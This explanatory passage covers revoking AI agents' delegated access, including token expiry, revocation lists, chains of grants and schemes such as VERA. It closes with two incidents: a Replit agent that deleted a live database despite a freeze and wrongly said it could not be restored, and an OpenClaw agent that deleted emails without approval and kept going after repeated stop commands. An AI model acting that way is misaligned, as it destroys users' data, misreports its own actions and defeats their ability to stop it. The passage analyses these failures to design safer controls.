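1. At 2.55 a login service issues the token, which carries a signature and an expiry time of 3.55.
2. At 3.00 the user revokes the agent's access, and the login service marks the token as cancelled in its own records.
3. At 3.10 the agent sends the token to the airline with an order. The airline checks the signature and the expiry time on its own computers, finds both in order and sells the ticket.
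4. The airline would accept the token in the same way until 3.55, so it works for 55 minutes after the revocation.

No part of this system has malfunctioned. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) traces the problem to systems that check authority when they issue a credential but not when the agent acts. There are several ways to shorten the time between the check and the action.

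| How the airline learns of the revocation | Longest the token works after 3.00 | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| It waits for a 60-minute token to expire | 55 minutes | The long gap |
| It waits for a 5-minute token to expire | 5 minutes | The agent needs 12 tokens an hour |
| It downloads a list of cancelled tokens every 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Every service has to keep its list current |
| The login service sends it a notice | Seconds, or until expiry if the notice is lost | The login service has to know whom to tell |
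| It asks the login service at each call | Almost none | Delay, and dependence on the login service |

Short expiry times are the simplest remedy, as long as the login service refuses to renew the token after a revocation. But an AI agent can spend the whole $1,500 in five minutes. Bucci and colleagues therefore treat a short lifetime as a way to limit the damage from an outdated grant, which should end when the reason for it does.

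Revocation lists come from an older technology, certificates, which are digital documents that tie a cryptographic key to its owner. In the simplest form, the authority that issued the certificates publishes the serial numbers of those it has revoked (Hope, *certificate revocation*). Korzhitskii and Carlsson report in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* that most certificates can be checked only against such lists or through an online status query, and that secure revocation remains an unsolved problem in practice. They add that no widely adopted procedure keeps a public, unalterable history of revocations. The Lisbon user would want such a history if she and the hotel later disagreed about when her "stop" took effect.

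A login service can also send a revocation signal to every service that accepts its tokens. GNUnet, a peer-to-peer networking system, does something similar for cryptographic keys. According to GNUnet's *REVOCATION*, it floods the network with each revocation notice so that every participant can check keys against a list on its own machine. Checking locally is fast, but a participant that missed a notice will accept the revoked key.

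Having the airline check with the login service at each call closes most of the gap. If each check takes 50 milliseconds and the agent makes 2,000 calls, the checks add 100 seconds to the booking. Dependence on the login service is a bigger problem, because if it goes down, the airline has to turn away legitimate customers or rely on old information. Bucci and colleagues observe that most systems carry on when they can't complete a check. They recommend refusing instead, except where the designers have justified an exception, such as emergency access to medical records. Even with a check at each call, a revocation can arrive just after the check, too late to stop that call.

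If 1,990 of the 2,000 calls are fare searches and ten are payments, the airline could check the searches locally and ask the login service only about the payments, which would add half a second in total. These checks don't help if the user pasted her card number into the conversation, because the airline doesn't check card numbers with a login service. She would have to ask her bank to block the card or the provider's use of it.

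### Actions already under way

The agent will have sent some requests before the revocation arrives. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that what a revocation can prevent depends on how far an action has progressed.

| State of the action at 3.00 | What revoking the agent's access does |
|---|---|
| The agent has not sent the order | Prevents it, if the airline knows of the revocation |
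| The airline has the order but has not processed it | Nothing, unless the airline also cancels the order |
| The agent sent the order and got no reply | Blocks a second attempt, but leaves the result of the first unknown |
| The hotel has received her passport number | Nothing, because the hotel already has it |

Revocation is most awkward when the agent never receives a reply to its last request. Suppose the agent orders the $780 flights, the connection fails before the airline replies, and the user then says "stop". She may or may not own two flights. The agent has to ask the airline whether the original order went through and count the $780 as spent until it knows.

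Ordinary software reduces the risk of buying twice by sending the same identifier with every attempt at an order, so the seller can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang explain that this is less dependable with a language model, because after a failed connection the model may make a new plan, such as choosing another flight, splitting the order or switching to a different booking tool. The new order carries a new identifier, so the airline has no reason to think it replaces the old one.

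Similarly, revoking access to the user's inbox stops the agent from reading more email but doesn't remove what it has already copied, so the provider needs separate controls on stored data.

Cancelling every credential at once can also do harm. After being told to stop, the Lisbon agent may still have to release the hotel room it is holding, which it can't do without access to the hotel's website. A better stop function would replace the agent's credential with a narrower one that lets it look up and cancel reservations but not make or pay for them.

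### Grants that depend on other grants

If the first agent has passed part of the booking to a second, whether revoking the first agent's grant should also end all the grants derived from it depends on why the user is revoking it. In *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, Cramer and Casini contrast an employee who moves to another job with one who has abused his access. The permissions that the first employee gave to colleagues should normally stand, while those that the second gave should be revoked along with his own.

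*Revocations* (Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues, 2001) classifies ways of revoking authority along three dimensions. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) gives step-by-step definitions for them.

- Propagation concerns the people further down the chain. A global revocation also removes permissions that depended on the recipient's. A local one removes only the recipient's, and the revoker reissues the recipient's grants in her own name.
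- Dominance concerns grants that the recipient holds from others. A weak revocation leaves them alone. A strong one removes those whose grantors depend on the revoker for their own right to grant.
- Resilience concerns what happens afterwards. A delete removes a permission, which someone else may then grant again, while a negative revocation adds a ban that lasts until someone lifts it.

With two options on each dimension, there are eight schemes. Cramer and Casini object that a weak ban contradicts itself, because a ban is meant to override other people's grants but a weak revocation leaves them in force.

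For dominance, a grantor is independent of the revoker if some chain of grants runs from the owner to that grantor without passing through the revoker. Suppose the Lisbon user, P, authorises agent A to arrange the trip. A authorises B to plan it and C to make payments, and B also authorises C to make payments. A then withdraws its grant to C. B isn't independent of A, because it holds its authority only through A, so a strong delete also removes B's grant to C, while a weak delete leaves it in place.

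Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for AI agents under which an agent keeps its access as long as one valid chain of grants still connects it to the source. If G is the whole set of grants and e is the one withdrawn, the agents that lose access are

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here reach(G) means everyone whom a chain of grants connects to the source, and the backslash means "leaving out". A, B and C are all connected to the user before A withdraws its grant. Nobody loses access afterwards, because B still connects C to the user. The table compares this with what happens when the user withdraws her grant to A. It also includes a tree cascade, which cuts off the recipient and everyone below it regardless of other grants.

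| Rule | A withdraws its grant to C | P withdraws her grant to A |
|---|---|---|
| Weak global delete | C keeps access through B | A, B and C lose access |
| Strong local delete | C loses access | A loses access; B and C keep it under new grants from P |
| Tree cascade | C loses access | A, B and C lose access |
| VERA | C keeps access through B | A, B and C lose access |

If the user had also authorised B directly, B would be independent of A, and C would keep its access even under the strong delete.

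VERA gives the better result if A withdrew because its own payments were finished, since B may still need C. If A withdrew because C had sent card details to a stranger, C should lose its access no matter who else had hired it. The graph is the same in both cases, so the revoking party has to state which effect it wants. When the user herself says "stop", the revocation should be global, because a local delete would leave her as the direct principal of B and C, two agents she may never have heard of.

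She might instead want to continue the booking and exclude only C. VERA makes this difficult, because it accepts a withdrawal only when the organisation responsible for the granting agent signs it. If another company runs B, the user can't withdraw B's grant herself. She can withdraw her own grant to A, but that ends the whole booking. A standing ban on C that overrides every other grant would match her instruction better, and Cramer and Casini include this kind of ban in their revised framework.

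When A and B both withdraw their grants to C, the software has to consider the two withdrawals together. Each withdrawal on its own cuts off nobody, because C keeps its access through the other grant. Liu and colleagues warn that a system that works out the two results separately and then combines them will leave C with access, although no valid grant remains.

To test their rule, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several grantors. In the simulated withdrawals, the shared agent still had another valid grant in 320 cases. The tree cascade cut the agent off in all of them, while VERA preserved its access. The test doesn't measure how often such withdrawals occur in real use, or how often the person withdrawing a grant would have wanted the shared agent to stop.

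Cascades can also stop too few agents. If a company revokes access only in its own records, it may miss an agent that another company runs, so the Lisbon user's hotel agent could keep booking after her flight agent has stopped. VERA's rule covers the hotel agent, but its design doesn't cover delivering the revocation notice, and a service can apply the rule only to revocations it has received. The rule is also wrong when an agent needs two people's agreement, as it does before committing the user and her colleague to a shared flat.

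The scheme of Hagström and colleagues also has a timing problem. Cramer and Casini describe a case in which A has granted access to both B and C. B is about to grant C access too, and A is about to revoke B's access with a strong global delete. If A acts first, C keeps its access, but if B acts first, C loses access along with B, although A never meant to withdraw C's. Two AI agents could take these steps within milliseconds of each other.

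### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database although its user had declared a "code and action freeze", ordering it to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with the agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

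Lemkin's screenshots, described in heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, show the agent stating that it ran a database command without permission because it "panicked" when the database appeared empty. A written project rule required it to get explicit permission before making changes. The agent's explanation is weak evidence of the cause, since a language model can produce a plausible reason after the fact. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it.

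According to SaaStr's own account, the biggest cause of the deletion was a design fault. The app used one database for both development and live data, so an agent that was supposed to be experimenting could destroy real records. The case is often remembered for Lemkin's complaint that he had told the agent "11 times in ALL CAPS" not to do something, but the same account links those warnings to unauthorised changes to the code, not to the deletion.

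More warnings would probably not have helped. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction to the model and did not change the agent's access to the database. A credential that could not write to the live database would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did. Replit has since adopted this safeguard, giving its agent a read-only copy of the live database instead of write access. Changes to the structure of the development database still carry over to the live one when the user publishes the app, but Replit flags those that could remove data and asks for approval.

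Separate databases do not freeze code, though. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent broke a later freeze seconds after he complained that nobody could enforce one. Replit also announced a planning-only mode, but SaaStr doubted that it would enforce a freeze. To enforce one, the platform would have to withdraw the agent's permission to edit files until the user restored it.

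### The OpenClaw inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had a similar experience in February 2026 with OpenClaw, the agent framework that Guo and colleagues used in their privacy tests. She had asked her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. In Yue's account, quoted by Willison, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so the model can continue working. She said the agent lost her instruction in the process and began deleting email.

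At 6.00 p.m., Summer Yue asked her OpenClaw agent what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6.01, 6.02 and 6.03, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that she lost more than 200 emails, while *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

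The compaction explanation comes from Yue, and she was not certain it was complete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed one. Compaction also can't fully explain why her later messages failed, because she sent them after the deletions had begun. One of the agent's commands included the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If the loop ran as a single command, the model may not have read her messages until it finished. The screenshots do not show whether that happened or the model read the messages and carried on.

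Zhou and Zhang identify the loss of approval limits in summaries as an open problem and suggest linking each claim in a summary to the original evidence. Software could also copy standing instructions word for word into every summary. Either measure might have preserved Yue's original condition, but the model would still have had to follow it. A credential that allowed the agent to read and label emails but not delete them would have been safer, because compaction can't change what a mail service accepts.

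She also needed a stop control that didn't depend on the model. A button on her phone could have ended the program on her computer and told the mail service to reject its credential. Ending the program would have stopped the agent's loop even if the model never read her messages, and cancelling the credential would have kept any copy running elsewhere out of her mail. Neither would have restored the emails the agent had already deleted, so the mail service should also keep deleted messages long enough for the user to recover them.
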